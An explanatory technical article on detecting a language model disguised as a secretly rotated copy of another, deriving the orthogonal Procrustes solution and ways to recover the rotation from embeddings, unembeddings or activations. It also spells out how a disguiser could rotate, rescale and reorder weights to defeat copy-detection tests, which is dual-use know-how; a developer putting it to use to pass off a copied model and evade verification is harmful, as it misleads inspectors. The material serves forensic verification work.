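# Orthogonal Procrustes alignment: recovering a hidden rotation between two language models

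## What a rotation of the residual stream changes and what it leaves the same

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the rotation that best maps one set of vectors onto another. It has a forensic use for language models. Anyone with a copy of a model can apply a secret rotation to its weights, so that they no longer resemble the original's but the model still produces the same outputs. Someone who has both models can compute the rotation and undo it.

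An inspector may need to check a developer's claim that a new model came from a fresh training run. The inspector (the examiner) has the weights of the new model (the suspect model) and an older one (the source model), and wants to know whether the suspect model is a disguised copy of the source model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how parties to an agreement on large-scale AI could check one another, includes among its goals verifying that trained models "were generated as claimed". Without such a check, a developer could present a rotated copy of last year's model as the product of three months of declared computing, and use that computing for something undeclared. Companies face a similar problem when a rival's product looks like a copy of their own. For such disputes, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, assume a trusted verifier with temporary access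 to the weights of both models, and the examiner here has the same access.

### The vector that every layer shares

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of d numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In a model with seven or eight billion weights, d is typically 4,096. The vector starts as the token's row in the embedding matrix E, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. It then passes through a series of layers, 32 in the 7-billion-weight Llama models. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Each part takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back to the vector through what is called a skip connection. At the end, an unembedding matrix,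 also with one row per vocabulary token, turns the final vector into one score per token. These scores, called logits, determine the model's probabilities for the next token.

A weight matrix touches the stream in one of two ways. Reading matrices take inner products with it: the query, key and value matrices of attention, the gate and up matrices of the MLP, and the unembedding. Writing matrices produce vectors that go into it: the embedding, the output matrix of attention and the down matrix of the MLP. Either way the basic unit is a row of d numbers, and it helps to lay out every matrix so that these are its rows. Reading with a matrix W is then xWᵀ, and writing with a matrix B is hB, where h holds the numbers that the layer has computed internally. (Common software stores writing matrices transposed, with d rows, so published formulas often carry a Qᵀ on the left where this layout has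 a Q on the right.)

The model normalizes the residual stream vector before each reading matrix, usually with RMSNorm. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain.

### Why the outputs stay the same

An orthogonal matrix Q is a d-by-d matrix with QQᵀ = I. Multiplying by it turns or mirrors the space and stretches nothing, so all lengths and angles survive. "Rotation" will cover the mirrorings too. Now rotate every row of d numbers in the model:

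E' = EQ, W' = WQ for every reading matrix, B' = BQ for every writing matrix.

Set the gains to 1 for the moment and follow one token through the rewritten model.

1. **Embedding.** The token's row in E' is its old row times Q. The stream starts at xQ instead of x.
2. **Normalization.** RMSNorm divides by √(‖x‖²/d + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Since ‖xQ‖² = xQQᵀxᵀ = ‖x‖², the divisor is the same number as before, and RMSNorm(xQ) = RMSNorm(x)Q.
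3. **Reading.** The layer computes RMSNorm(x)Q(WQ)ᵀ = RMSNorm(x)QQᵀWᵀ = RMSNorm(x)Wᵀ. Both copies of Q cancel, so the queries, the keys, the values and the inputs to the MLP's neurons are the numbers that the source model computes.
4. **Inside the layer.** The softmax of attention, the position information that many models mix into queries and keys, and the activation function of the MLP act on those numbers only. The result h does not change.
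5. **Writing.** The layer produces hBQ, which is its old output y = hB, rotated.
6. **Skip connection.** xQ + yQ = (x + y)Q. The stream is still the old stream times Q, and the next part of the model starts again at step 2.

After the last layer the unembedding reads the stream as in step 3, and the logits come out equal.

*GLF-Q* (2026), a paper on compressing image models, writes out step 2 with the ε included. It also covers learned position embeddings and any bias added to the stream, which are rotated by Q, and a bias added to the final scores, which doesn't change. The two models agree in exact arithmetic and differ by rounding error on a computer. *KroQuant* (2026) measured how far several normalizations deviate from step 2 under a random rotation, and the largest error for RMSNorm was 1.7 × 10⁻⁶.

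The matrix has to be orthogonal because of the RMSNorm in step 2. The other steps would work with any invertible matrix S, as long as its inverse is put in the right places. But if S stretches some directions more than others, it changes RMSNorm's divisor by a factor that varies from one vector to the next. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which studies how much of a model an outsider can extract through its public interface, restricts its argument to orthogonal matrices for the same reason. Zhang and Goldstein (2026) prove the converse in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*: a linear map that commutes with RMSNorm must preserve every length, so it must be orthogonal. The examiner therefore only needs to search orthogonal matrices.

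Besides the rotation, the disguiser can choose one other number, an overall scale. If the disguiser multiplies the embedding and all the writing matrices by a positive constant c, the stream becomes cxQ, and RMSNorm divides out the c before any matrix reads the stream. This cancellation is very slightly inexact unless the disguiser also multiplies RMSNorm's ε by c². The examiner can recover c as the ratio of the overall size of E' to that of E, and c has no effect on the estimate of Q.

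### One rotation for the whole model

Step 6 requires the disguiser to use the same rotation at every layer. Suppose the stream x arrives at some layer rotated by Q₁, and the layer adds its output y rotated by Q₂. The next reading matrix then receives xQ₁ + yQ₂. To recover x + y for every x and y, it would need a single matrix M with Q₁M = I and Q₂M = I, so Q₁ = Q₂. Zhang and Goldstein make this argument for the attention part and conclude that the rotation of the stream must be identical across all layers. *ARO* (2026), which approaches the symmetry from the design of training algorithms, applies the same constraint to the embeddings, every layer and the output head. The argument assumes that x and y can be any vectors. Zhang and Goldstein note that their list omits transformations that preserve the outputs only for some particular weights.

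The activations inside a layer are not tied to the rest of the model in this way. *ConQuR* (2026), a compression method, gives each layer its own extra rotation between the value matrix and the output matrix, and someone disguising a model could do the same. These rotations hide the layers a little better but don't hide the embedding table, where E' = EQ involves no gains, attention heads or neurons. Recovering Q from that table gives the Q used in every layer.

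The matrix Q has d² entries, but the condition QQᵀ = I imposes d(d+1)/2 independent constraints, which leaves d(d−1)/2 free parameters. At d = 4,096 that is 8,386,560 parameters, too many to guess but few enough to fit, since an embedding table for 32,000 tokens at the same width has 131 million entries. The best-fitting Q has a closed-form solution, the polar factor of a d-by-d matrix built from the two models' embedding tables.

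### Folding the gains

The gains that step 2 left out do not commute with a rotation. For example, with d = 2, gains of 1 and 2 turn the normalized vector (1, 1) into (1, 2). A quarter turn sends any (a, b) to (−b, a), so rotating after the gains gives (−2, 1). Rotating first gives (−1, 1), which the gains turn into (−1, 2). The results differ because each gain scales one fixed coordinate, while the rotation mixes the coordinates.

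Moving the gains into the weights solves this problem. Each reading matrix W is applied to the stream only after the gains, and RMSNorm(x) diag(g) Wᵀ = RMSNorm(x) (W diag(g))ᵀ, where diag(g) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal. Replacing W by W diag(g) and setting all the gains to 1 therefore gives the same model. *DOTResize* (2025), a method for making models narrower, uses this gain folding as a preliminary step. In the small example, a reading row (w₁, w₂) becomes (w₁, 2w₂), and the quarter turn takes it to (−2w₂, w₁). Its inner product with the rotated vector (−1, 1) is w₁ + 2w₂, as in the original model.

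A disguiser need not leave the gains at 1. After rotating, they can pick any nonzero gains g' and divide them out of the weights again, which gives W' = W diag(g) Q diag(1/g'). For the examiner this is no obstacle, since both sets of gains are there to read in the two models. Folding each model's gains into its own weights gives

W' diag(g') = W diag(g) Q,

and the arbitrary choice of g' has dropped out.

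All this assumes a pre-norm model, one that normalizes the stream just before a layer reads it. *QuaRot* (2024), which uses rotations to run models at four bits per number, and *DOTResize* both state this assumption. Some architectures also normalize a layer's output just before adding it to the stream. In those models, the gains sit between the writing matrix and the stream, so they can't be merged into a later matrix. If the gains all differ in size, the only rotations that still preserve the outputs are reorderings of the coordinates combined with sign flips, which makes the model much harder to disguise with a rotation.

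LayerNorm, the older normalization that GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the mean of the d coordinates before it rescales, which deletes the vector's component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). A rotation generally moves that direction, but the code still deletes the component along (1, 1, …, 1). In *KroQuant*'s test, the error was 0.92 for LayerNorm and 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ for RMSNorm. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the remedy, which comes from an earlier compression method called SliceGPT, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives the formula. LayerNorm of x equals RMSNorm of xM, followed by gains and offsets, where M = I − J/d and J is the matrix of all ones. The writing matrices can absorb M and the reading matrices can absorb the gains and offsets, which leaves an RMSNorm model that rotates freely. An examiner should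 therefore convert both models to this form before comparing them. A disguiser who wants to keep the LayerNorm code must choose a Q that leaves the all-ones direction in place, but at d = 4,096 this removes only 4,095 of the 8.4 million degrees of freedom.

### What the examiner has to undo

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, combine these moves with a few others into a recipe for disguising a Llama-architecture model, and they prove that the outputs stay the same. They write the divisor in the normalization as a variance, but the proof holds only if this means the mean square, as in RMSNorm, because a rotation does not preserve a true variance. In the row layout used above, their recipe and its reversal look like this.

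| Weights | In the disguised model | What the examiner does |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | EQ | Estimates Q from it |
| Gains | Any nonzero g' | Folds them into the reading matrices that follow |
| Query and key matrices | R W diag(g) Q diag(1/g') | Folds, multiplies by Qᵀ on the right; R remains |
| Value and gate matrices, unembedding | W diag(g) Q diag(1/g') | Folds, multiplies by Qᵀ on the right |
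| MLP up matrix | c W diag(g) Q diag(1/g') | Folds, multiplies by Qᵀ on the right; c remains |
| Attention output matrix | BQ | Multiplies by Qᵀ on the right |
| MLP down matrix | (1/c) BQ | Multiplies by Qᵀ on the right; 1/c remains |

R and c differ between layers. The constant c doesn't change the outputs, because the up matrix multiplies by it and the down matrix divides by it. R is a rotation inside the attention part, and separate heads and position encodings restrict it much more than the table suggests. Zhu and colleagues also reorder the neurons of each MLP and the coordinates of the stream. The reordering of the stream doesn't need to be listed separately, because a permutation matrix is orthogonal and can be combined with Q into a single orthogonal matrix. R, c and the order of the neurons each affect only one layer, so they can be dealt with after Q is undone and the stream is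 back in its old coordinates.

Some models, including Qwen2.5-0.5B, use one table E for both embedding and unembedding. In the disguised copy, the embedding has to be EQ and the unembedding has to be E diag(g) Q diag(1/g'), where g and g' are the gains of the final normalization in the source and the copy. For a general rotation Q, these two tables differ unless the gains are all equal. The copy then has to store two tables where the source has one, which can reveal the disguise before the model is run.

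### What a direct comparison of weights shows

If the examiner compares the two tables directly, without aligning them, they look unrelated. Under a random rotation, the cosine between a token's old row and its new one is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.016 at d = 4,096, the same as for two unrelated vectors. The squared distance between E and EQ is about twice the squared size of E, as it would be for two unrelated tables of equal size.

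Zhu and colleagues tried a more careful comparison on a disguised copy. Their test pairs each row in one model's up matrices with a row in the other's by cosine similarity. It then checks whether the pairing puts the rows in their original order, as it should when one model descends from the other, and returns a p-value. Between Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, which was fine-tuned from it, the p-value was below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number the software could hold. Between Llama-2-7B and its disguised copy, whose outputs are identical, it was 0.517. Between Llama-2-7B and the original LLaMA-7B, which Meta trained separately, it was 0.595. The disguise probably also shuffled the neurons, which would defeat this test without any rotation, so the 0.517 does not isolate the effect of Q, though the cosines above show that Q alone would have been enough.

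The rotation does not change the inner products between token embeddings, since E'E'ᵀ = EQQᵀEᵀ = EEᵀ. The length of every row and each token's nearest neighbours within its own table therefore stay the same. So do the singular values of the folded weight matrices and every norm computed from them, which Zhang and Goldstein suggest as preliminary indicators of similarity. Attention scores are also unchanged. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proposes to hide a user's text from the server that runs a model by multiplying the embeddings by orthogonal matrices, so that the server can no longer look up the nearest embedding in the original coordinates. But the paper acknowledges that the server could record the attention scores of each head and layer and use them as a fingerprint.

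Openly rotated models are fairly common. *QuaRot* and *ConQuR* rotate a model's activations because the rotated numbers are easier to store in a few bits, and the rotation does not change the full-precision outputs. The same few matrix multiplications could disguise a model, but finding a rotation does not by itself show bad intent.

There seems to be no public case of someone disguising a released model with a general rotation. Zhu and colleagues made the rotated copies in their experiments themselves. The one leaked model they examined, Mistral's Miqu-70B, did not need unrotating. The plain test on the up matrices linked it to Llama 2 70B, again with a p-value too small for the software to represent. Zhang and Goldstein write that the transformations inside the attention layers are the identity "in almost all real-world scenarios", including every model in LeaFBench, a benchmark for detecting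 copied models. They also say that analysing the embedding table alone is typically enough unless someone has deliberately obfuscated the model. Their observations are good evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, pruning and continued training, but weak evidence about how often people disguise models, because the makers of models with a known lineage mostly had no reason to hide it.

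## Computing the rotation from the token embeddings

If the suspect model is an exact rotated copy, Q carries each row of the source model's embedding table E onto the matching row of the suspect's table E'. Further training or rounding disturbs the rows a little, and then no rotation fits exactly. So the examiner looks for the orthogonal matrix with the smallest total squared error. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

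minimize ‖EΩ − E'‖² over all orthogonal d-by-d matrices Ω.

Here Ω is any candidate, Q is the matrix the disguiser used, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. For now, we assume that both models use the same tokenizer, so row i stands for the same token in both tables.

### Deriving the solution

Multiplying out the square gives

‖EΩ − E'‖² = ‖EΩ‖² + ‖E'‖² − 2 tr((EΩ)ᵀE'),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths, so ‖EΩ‖² = ‖E‖², and the first two terms are the same for every candidate. Minimizing the error therefore means maximizing the trace in the last term, which is

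tr(ΩᵀM), with M = EᵀE'.

The rotation depends on the embeddings only through the matrix M = EᵀE', which is d × d regardless of vocabulary size. M is a sum with one term per token, the outer product of the token's row in E with its row in E'.

Now take the singular value decomposition M = USVᵀ. U and V are orthogonal, and S is diagonal with entries s₁, …, s_d, none of them negative. Matrices inside a trace can move around in a cycle, so

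tr(ΩᵀUSVᵀ) = tr(S VᵀΩᵀU) = s₁z₁₁ + s₂z₂₂ + … + s_d z_dd, where Z = VᵀΩᵀU.

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too. Its rows have length 1, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore at most s₁ + … + s_d, and it reaches that value when Z is the identity. Solving VᵀΩᵀU = I for Ω gives the estimate

Q̂ = UVᵀ,

and the remaining squared error is ‖E‖² + ‖E'‖² − 2(s₁ + … + s_d).

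UVᵀ is the polar factor of M. M can be written as (USUᵀ)(UVᵀ), a symmetric stretch followed by a rotation, and the name comes from the similar way of writing a complex number as a length times a direction. Higham (1986), in *Computing the Polar Decomposition*, proves that the polar factor gives the best fit and its negative gives the worst. He also shows that the polar factor is the orthogonal matrix nearest to M.

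### Why an exact copy gives back Q

For an exact copy, M = EᵀE' = EᵀEQ. The matrix EᵀE is symmetric, and for any column vector v, vᵀEᵀEv = ‖Ev‖², which is never negative. If E has rank d, then Ev is zero only when v is zero, so EᵀE is positive definite. It then has an eigendecomposition EᵀE = PΛPᵀ, with P orthogonal and every entry of the diagonal matrix Λ positive. Substituting this gives

M = PΛPᵀQ = PΛ(QᵀP)ᵀ.

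P and QᵀP are orthogonal and Λ is diagonal and positive, so this is a singular value decomposition of M with U = P and V = QᵀP. The polar factor is UVᵀ = PPᵀQ = Q. Software may return a different U and V, for instance with the signs of matching columns flipped, but the product UVᵀ is the same as long as M is invertible.

Here is an example with d = 2 and three tokens. Let E have the rows (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and let

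Q = [[0.6, 0.8], [−0.8, 0.6]].

The disguised table E' = EQ has the rows (0.6, 0.8), (−1.6, 1.2) and (−0.2, 1.4). From the two tables the examiner computes

M = EᵀE' = [[0.4, 2.2], [−3.4, 3.8]].

M is not Q, since it still contains the stretch EᵀE = [[2, 1], [1, 5]]. In two dimensions, we can do the maximization by hand. A candidate without a reflection has the form [[a, b], [−b, a]] with a² + b² = 1. Its trace with M is 0.4a + 2.2b + 3.4b + 3.8a = 4.2a + 5.6b. The largest possible value is √(4.2² + 5.6²) = 7, at a = 4.2/7 = 0.6 and b = 5.6/7 = 0.8, which are the entries of Q. A candidate with a reflection has the form [[a, b], [b, −a]] and reaches at most √13, about 3.6. The polar factor is therefore exactly Q. The squared error is ‖E‖² + ‖E'‖² − 2·7 = 7 + 7 − 14 = 0.

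### The history of the solution

The orthogonal Procrustes problem comes from psychology. In factor analysis, a researcher explains many test scores by a few hidden traits, but the analysis fixes the axes of the trait space only up to a rotation. To compare two studies, the researcher therefore has to rotate one table of results onto the other. The problem is named after Procrustes, a robber in Greek myth who made his victims fit an iron bed by stretching or cutting their legs.

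Ten Berge credits the solution to five publications, from Green in 1952 to Cliff and Schönemann in 1966. Most people cite Schönemann's version, which removed Green's requirement that the tables have full column rank.

The same problem arises for spacecraft and proteins, but there the solution can't be a reflection, because neither can turn into its mirror image. In 1965, Grace Wahba asked for the proper rotation that best matches a set of directions measured on a spacecraft to the same directions in a reference frame (Markley, *Attitude Determination Using Vector Observations*). In 1976, the crystallographer Wolfgang Kabsch published a method for laying one molecule over another. If UVᵀ is a reflection, flipping the sign of the direction with the smallest singular value corrects it (Weisstein, *Orthogonal Procrustes Problem*).

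An examiner should leave out the correction that forces the estimate to be a rotation. Reflections preserve a model's outputs just as rotations do, and a random orthogonal matrix is a reflection half the time. If the disguiser used a reflection, the corrected estimate is wrong in only one direction out of 4,096, with a normalized trace of 0.9995, so the mistake would be easy to overlook.

### Why the embedding table is a good place to start

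To set up the problem, the examiner needs paired rows, meaning rows from the two models that are known to correspond. The examiner can get them from the embedding tables without running either model, because the tokenizer lists which token each row belongs to.

The table also has many more rows than columns, about 31 per dimension with 128,256 rows and d = 4,096. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would still give nearly eight. For an exact copy in exact arithmetic, 4,096 linearly independent rows would be enough to determine Q, so the examiner can estimate Q from part of the vocabulary and check it on the rest.

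Ordinary regression of E' on E would also recover Q from an exact copy, since (EᵀE)⁻¹EᵀE' = Q. But regression allows any d-by-d matrix, and only orthogonal ones leave a model's outputs unchanged. The Procrustes fit allows only orthogonal matrices, the ones a disguiser could have used, so it has about half as many free parameters.

### When the answer is unique

The solution is unique when M is invertible, which for an exact copy means that E has rank d. *What is the Polar Decomposition?* (2020) gives an example where uniqueness fails, a 3-by-3 matrix of rank 2 whose polar factor has one entry that can be any number of absolute value 1. If the factor must be real, that entry can be only 1 or −1.

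In the two-dimensional example, suppose the examiner had only the first token, with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The first row of Q must then be (0.6, 0.8), and the second must have length 1 and be perpendicular to it. Both (−0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) qualify, and the data fit both equally well.

In general, suppose that M has k singular values equal to zero. Put the matching k columns of U and V into U₂ and V₂, and the other columns into U₁ and V₁. Then every matrix of the form

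U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂TV₂ᵀ, with T any k-by-k orthogonal matrix,

fits equally well. For an exact copy the U₁V₁ᵀ part is correct, and T is what the table leaves open. It has k(k−1)/2 free parameters, plus a choice between turning and mirroring. Software won't necessarily warn the examiner about this. It will return one of the possible matrices, with an arbitrary T, so it is worth looking at the singular values before trusting the result.

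The clearest case of missing rank is a byte-level model, whose embedding table has about 256 rows and so can determine the rotation in at most about 256 of the 4,096 dimensions. A milder case is a LayerNorm model converted to RMSNorm form. The conversion removes the all-ones direction from every embedding row, so the table has rank at most d−1 and one sign in the estimated rotation is undetermined. The undetermined sign is harmless because nothing in the converted model writes to that direction. The examiner can also delete the direction from the reading matrices before comparing them.

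Small nonzero singular values cause numerical problems. Zhang and Goldstein, whose method uses the same step, warn that the polar factor becomes ill-conditioned when many singular values are close to zero. For an invertible matrix, Higham shows that a small relative error changes the polar factor, to first order, by at most about 2.4 times that error times the condition number (the size of the matrix times the size of its inverse). For an exact copy, the singular values of M are the squares of those of E, so a thousandfold spread in E's singular values becomes a millionfold spread in M's. With a condition number of a million, single-precision rounding errors of 6 × 10⁻⁸ could change the polar factor by up to about 14 percent. In double precision the same bound is below one part in a billion, so the examiner should convert both tables to double precision before multiplying them.

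### What it costs

Forming M takes one multiplication and one addition per token for each of its d² entries, or about 2.2 trillion such pairs for 128,256 tokens at d = 4,096. The singular value decomposition takes roughly 12d³ pairs by Higham's count, or 0.8 trillion. Forming M therefore takes more arithmetic, though the decomposition runs less efficiently on modern hardware. The whole computation takes minutes on one server. Each of the two tables takes 4.2 gigabytes in double precision, but the examiner can read them in blocks of rows and add each block's contribution to M, which takes only 134 megabytes.

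The examiner needs only the product UVᵀ, which Higham computes by Newton's method, without the full decomposition. The method starts from X = M and repeatedly replaces X by the average of X and the inverse of its transpose. Each step leaves U and V unchanged and replaces every singular value s by (s + 1/s)/2, which pushes it towards 1. In the example, the larger singular value of M is 5.30, and it goes to 2.75, 1.55, 1.10, 1.004 and 1.00001 in five steps. Very large or very small singular values slow the early convergence, so Higham rescales X during the iteration. On a test matrix whose singular values ran from 1 to 25⁴, rescaling cut the number of steps from 22 to 7. Seven steps take about 8d³ pairs, a third fewer than the decomposition. Newton's method needs an invertible M, so for a table of lower rank the examiner should use the singular value decomposition.

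### Overall scale, unused rows and duplicates

If the disguiser multiplied the embedding table by a positive constant c, then M = cEᵀEQ. The singular values are multiplied by c, but U and V do not change, so the estimate of Q does not change either. Crosilla, in *Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences*, credits Schönemann and Carroll (1970) with adding a scale factor to the problem. The least-squares value of c is (s₁ + … + s_d)/‖E‖². This equals ‖E'‖/‖E‖ for an exact copy and is smaller than that ratio for an imperfect copy.

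Some rows of the embedding table may be unused. Qwen2.5-0.5B has a tokenizer with 151,665 tokens and an embedding table with 151,936 rows, so 271 rows are padding that no text ever uses. In a model with a separate unembedding, a disguiser can overwrite these rows with anything without changing the outputs. Because the fit minimizes squared error, one very long row can outweigh many ordinary ones. Suppose the two-dimensional example had a fourth, unused token with the row (1, 0) in the source model, and the disguiser replaced that row with (0, −10). M becomes [[0.4, −7.8], [−3.4, 3.8]], and the best fit is now a reflection with first row (−0.29, −0.96), which is far from Q.

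The examiner should leave out rows for tokens that the tokenizer can't produce and for special tokens that the developer reserved but never used. A rotation preserves the length of each row, so a row whose length differs greatly between the two tables after correcting for overall scale is suspect, and the examiner can drop it or give it less weight.

Weighting or dropping tokens does not bias the result. If each token's term in M has its own weight, an exact copy gives M = EᵀDEQ, where D is the diagonal matrix of weights. When the weights are positive, EᵀDE is still positive definite, so the polar factor is still Q. A weight of zero drops the row, which is fine as long as the remaining rows have rank d. Markley includes such weights in Wahba's problem so that better measurements count for more. Here, it is sensible to scale all rows to length 1 so that no single token can dominate.

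Duplicate rows need no special treatment. If two tokens have the same embedding, their shared row has a weight of 2. Duplicates don't add to the rank, however, so the figure of 31 rows per dimension can overstate how much information the table holds.

### The unembedding as a second estimate

Folding the final gains into the unembedding matrix puts it in the same form as the embedding table. Let H be the source model's folded unembedding and H' the suspect's. If the suspect is a rotated copy, then H' = HQ, so the polar factor of HᵀH' should be the same Q computed from the embedding table.

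A disguiser can add the same vector to every row of the unembedding without changing the probabilities, because all the logits at a given position shift by the same amount. The examiner can cancel this by subtracting each unembedding table's average row from all of its rows before multiplying the two tables. Kabsch's method centres its points in the same way. The embedding table doesn't need this step, because adding a constant vector to its rows would change their lengths and therefore the divisor in RMSNorm.

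In a model that stores the two tables separately, the tables hold different numbers, so agreement between the two estimates is a meaningful check. The trace of one estimate times the transpose of the other, divided by d, is 1 if the estimates agree and about 0 if they are unrelated. The examiner can also measure how well HQ̂ matches H', using the Q̂ from the embedding. This is a held-out test because H was not used to estimate Q̂.

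The examiner can also add the products EᵀE' and HᵀH'. For an exact copy, the sum is (EᵀE + HᵀH)Q, and its polar factor is Q as long as the rows of E and H together span all d dimensions. This helps when the rows of E alone don't span them, although in a byte-level model E and H together still span only about 512 dimensions.

Models with tied embeddings use one table for both embedding and unembedding. If the source model is tied and the suspect stores two tables, the examiner first compares E with the suspect's embedding. The examiner then folds the source's final gains into E and compares the result, E diag(g), with the suspect's folded unembedding. Both estimates use the same source table, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the source side, but the suspect's two tables are still separate evidence.

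If the suspect is also tied, the disguiser had much less freedom, because the single table must satisfy EQ = E diag(g) Q diag(1/g'). If E has full rank, Q can have a nonzero entry in row i and column j only where the source's gain gᵢ equals the suspect's gain g'ⱼ (up to the overall scale). When the source's gains all differ, Q can only reorder the coordinates and flip signs. The examiner can then find the new order by matching equal gains alone, and use the polar factor as a check.

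### MDIR, a published method built on this step

Zhang and Goldstein's *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction* (MDIR), posted in August 2025 and revised in 2026, uses this calculation to test whether one model's weights come from another's. It needs only the weights and handles one pair of matrices at a time, so it can run on modest hardware.

1. Multiply the two embedding tables to get a d-by-d matrix.
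2. Compute the polar factor. Zhang and Goldstein use an iteration built from matrix multiplications, which drives the singular values towards 1 as Newton's method does.
3. Find the reordering of coordinates closest to the polar factor. This is the permutation matrix that picks one entry from each row and column with the largest possible sum, and a standard assignment solver finds it.
4. Convert that sum into a p-value.
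5. If the p-value is small enough, take the permutation as the rotation. Otherwise keep the polar factor.

The paper is inconsistent about the order of the product in its first step. The text uses E'ᵀE, which for a rotated copy equals QᵀEᵀE and has polar factor Qᵀ. Algorithm 1 uses EᵀE', whose polar factor is Q in the row convention used here. The two products are transposes of each other, so the sum in step 3 is the same and the permutation is transposed. The order matters when the examiner undoes the rotation in the layers, because the wrong choice rotates the weights in the wrong direction. One row is enough to check the order. In the example, the first token's row (1, 0) should go to (0.6, 0.8), but Qᵀ sends it to (0.6, −0.8).

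Developers usually reuse models by fine-tuning them or continuing their training, which leaves the coordinates in place. The polar factor is then close to the identity, and step 3 removes the small errors by replacing it with an exact permutation. The step also works for models of different widths. Meta pruned Llama-3.2-1B from Llama-3.1-8B, which is twice as wide, so the product of their embedding tables is rectangular. In Zhang and Goldstein's plot of this product's polar factor, the large entries lie along irregular slanted lines with a slope of about one half, which indicates that pruning kept half of the coordinates.

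A secret rotation is harder for this test to detect. If the disguiser drew Q at random, the polar factor is a random-looking orthogonal matrix, and no permutation comes close to it. At d = 4,096, the best permutation would reach a sum of roughly 6 percent of the maximum, as it would for two unrelated models. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that when the embedding test finds nothing, a general orthogonal matrix may be hiding the relationship, and they say the examiner should carry on with the polar factor. The recovered matrix is then still correct, but its entries are not evidence of copying. The evidence has to come from how well the matrix maps E onto E' and whether it also fits weights not used in the estimate.

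## Estimating the rotation from activations, and how much probe text it takes

Sometimes the examiner can't use the embedding table. A developer can retrain a rotated model's embeddings, or install a new table for a new tokenizer, while leaving the layers almost untouched. Or the terms of an inspection may let the examiner run the suspect model but not read its weights. The examiner can then estimate the rotation from activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. If the source model's residual stream at a given layer and position is x, the rotated copy's is xQ. Running the same text through both models therefore gives a pair of corresponding rows, x and xQ, for each token at each layer.

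If the developer changed only the embeddings, the two streams start from different vectors and no longer match exactly. But the layers still read and write in the rotated coordinates, so if the model still works, its stream should come close to xQ within a few layers. It then makes sense to record activations from the middle layers.

An examiner who is allowed to run the model but not read its weights can often still get the embeddings. In models that don't add position embeddings, the stream before the first layer is the token's row of E'. The examiner can run every token in the vocabulary once, record this stream to get the whole table, and then calculate the rotation from the embeddings as before.

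A developer who controls the recording software could apply a further secret rotation to each layer's activations before handing them over. Estimating Q separately for each layer would still work, but nothing protects the examiner from a developer who supplies invented activations.

### The procedure

1. Run the probe text through both models, feeding them the same tokens.
2. Record the residual stream at the same layers and positions in both models. For each layer l, this gives a table X_l for the source model and a table Y_l for the suspect, with one row per position.
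3. Subtract each table's average row from all of its rows. Then divide each table by the root-mean-square length of its rows.
4. Compute X_lᵀY_l for every recorded layer and add the results to get a d-by-d matrix M.
5. Compute the polar factor of M.

For an exact copy, the average row of Y_l is the average row of X_l times Q, so after subtracting the averages, each row of Y_l is still the matching row of X_l times Q. M is then (ΣX_lᵀX_l)Q, which has the same form as EᵀEQ, and its polar factor is Q. The average rows can serve as a small test of the estimate, which should map the average row of X_l to that of Y_l even though neither average was used in the fit. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses the same recipe one layer at a time to rotate a model's activations on text in other languages towards its activations on the matching English text.

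The examiner can pool the layers because Q is the same at all of them. The rescaling in step 3 is needed because the residual stream usually gets longer as layers add to it. *StateBridge* (2026), a paper on passing hidden states between language models, reports that in Qwen3-4B the vectors after the last layer are on average about 140 times as long as the input embeddings. Products of rows grow with the square of the length, so without rescaling, one row from the last layer would count as much as about 19,600 embedding rows.

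Pooling rows across layers adds less information than the same number of independent rows would, because each layer makes a fairly small change to the residual stream and rows from adjacent layers are nearly the same. Recording every fourth layer therefore loses little. Computing one estimate per layer before pooling is a useful check that the estimates agree.

### The minimum number of rows

Without noise, each new linearly independent row determines where Q sends one more direction. As with an embedding table of low rank, n independent rows leave (d−n)(d−n−1)/2 parameters free. Li (2026) proves this count in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, a note on when separately trained models can share a representation. At d = 4,096, half the necessary rows (2,048) determine three quarters of the 8.4 million parameters, and 4,095 rows determine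 everything except one sign. The examiner can't rule out reflections, so fixing that sign takes one more row, for a minimum of 4,096.

In most models, eight texts of 512 tokens give at most 4,089 different rows at any one layer, seven short of the 4,096 needed. These models put the same start token at the beginning of every text, and the activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position, so the first row is identical in all eight texts. A ninth text or a second layer would make up the difference.

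Liu, Giannella and Kargupta (2006) found the same minimum in research on data privacy. Their paper, *An Attacker's View of Distance Preserving Maps for Privacy Preserving Data Mining*, studies organizations that multiply their private records by a secret orthogonal matrix before publishing them. An attacker who knows as many linearly independent original records as there are dimensions, and which published records they became, can recover all the others exactly. With fewer known records, the attacker picks at random from the matrices that fit, which works well for records close to the span of the known ones.

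Giannella, Liu and Kargupta (2009), in *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs*, corrected the 2006 formula for the attacker's chance of success and tested the attack. Their attacker knows some original records but must first work out which published records they match. On a real dataset with 16 dimensions, an attacker with four known records could estimate another record to within 7 percent with probability above 0.8. Matching four records to their published versions leaves 66 of the 120 parameters of a 16-by-16 rotation undetermined. A few matched pairs can therefore be enough to estimate some private records well while most of the matrix is still unknown, but unrotating weights requires the whole matrix.

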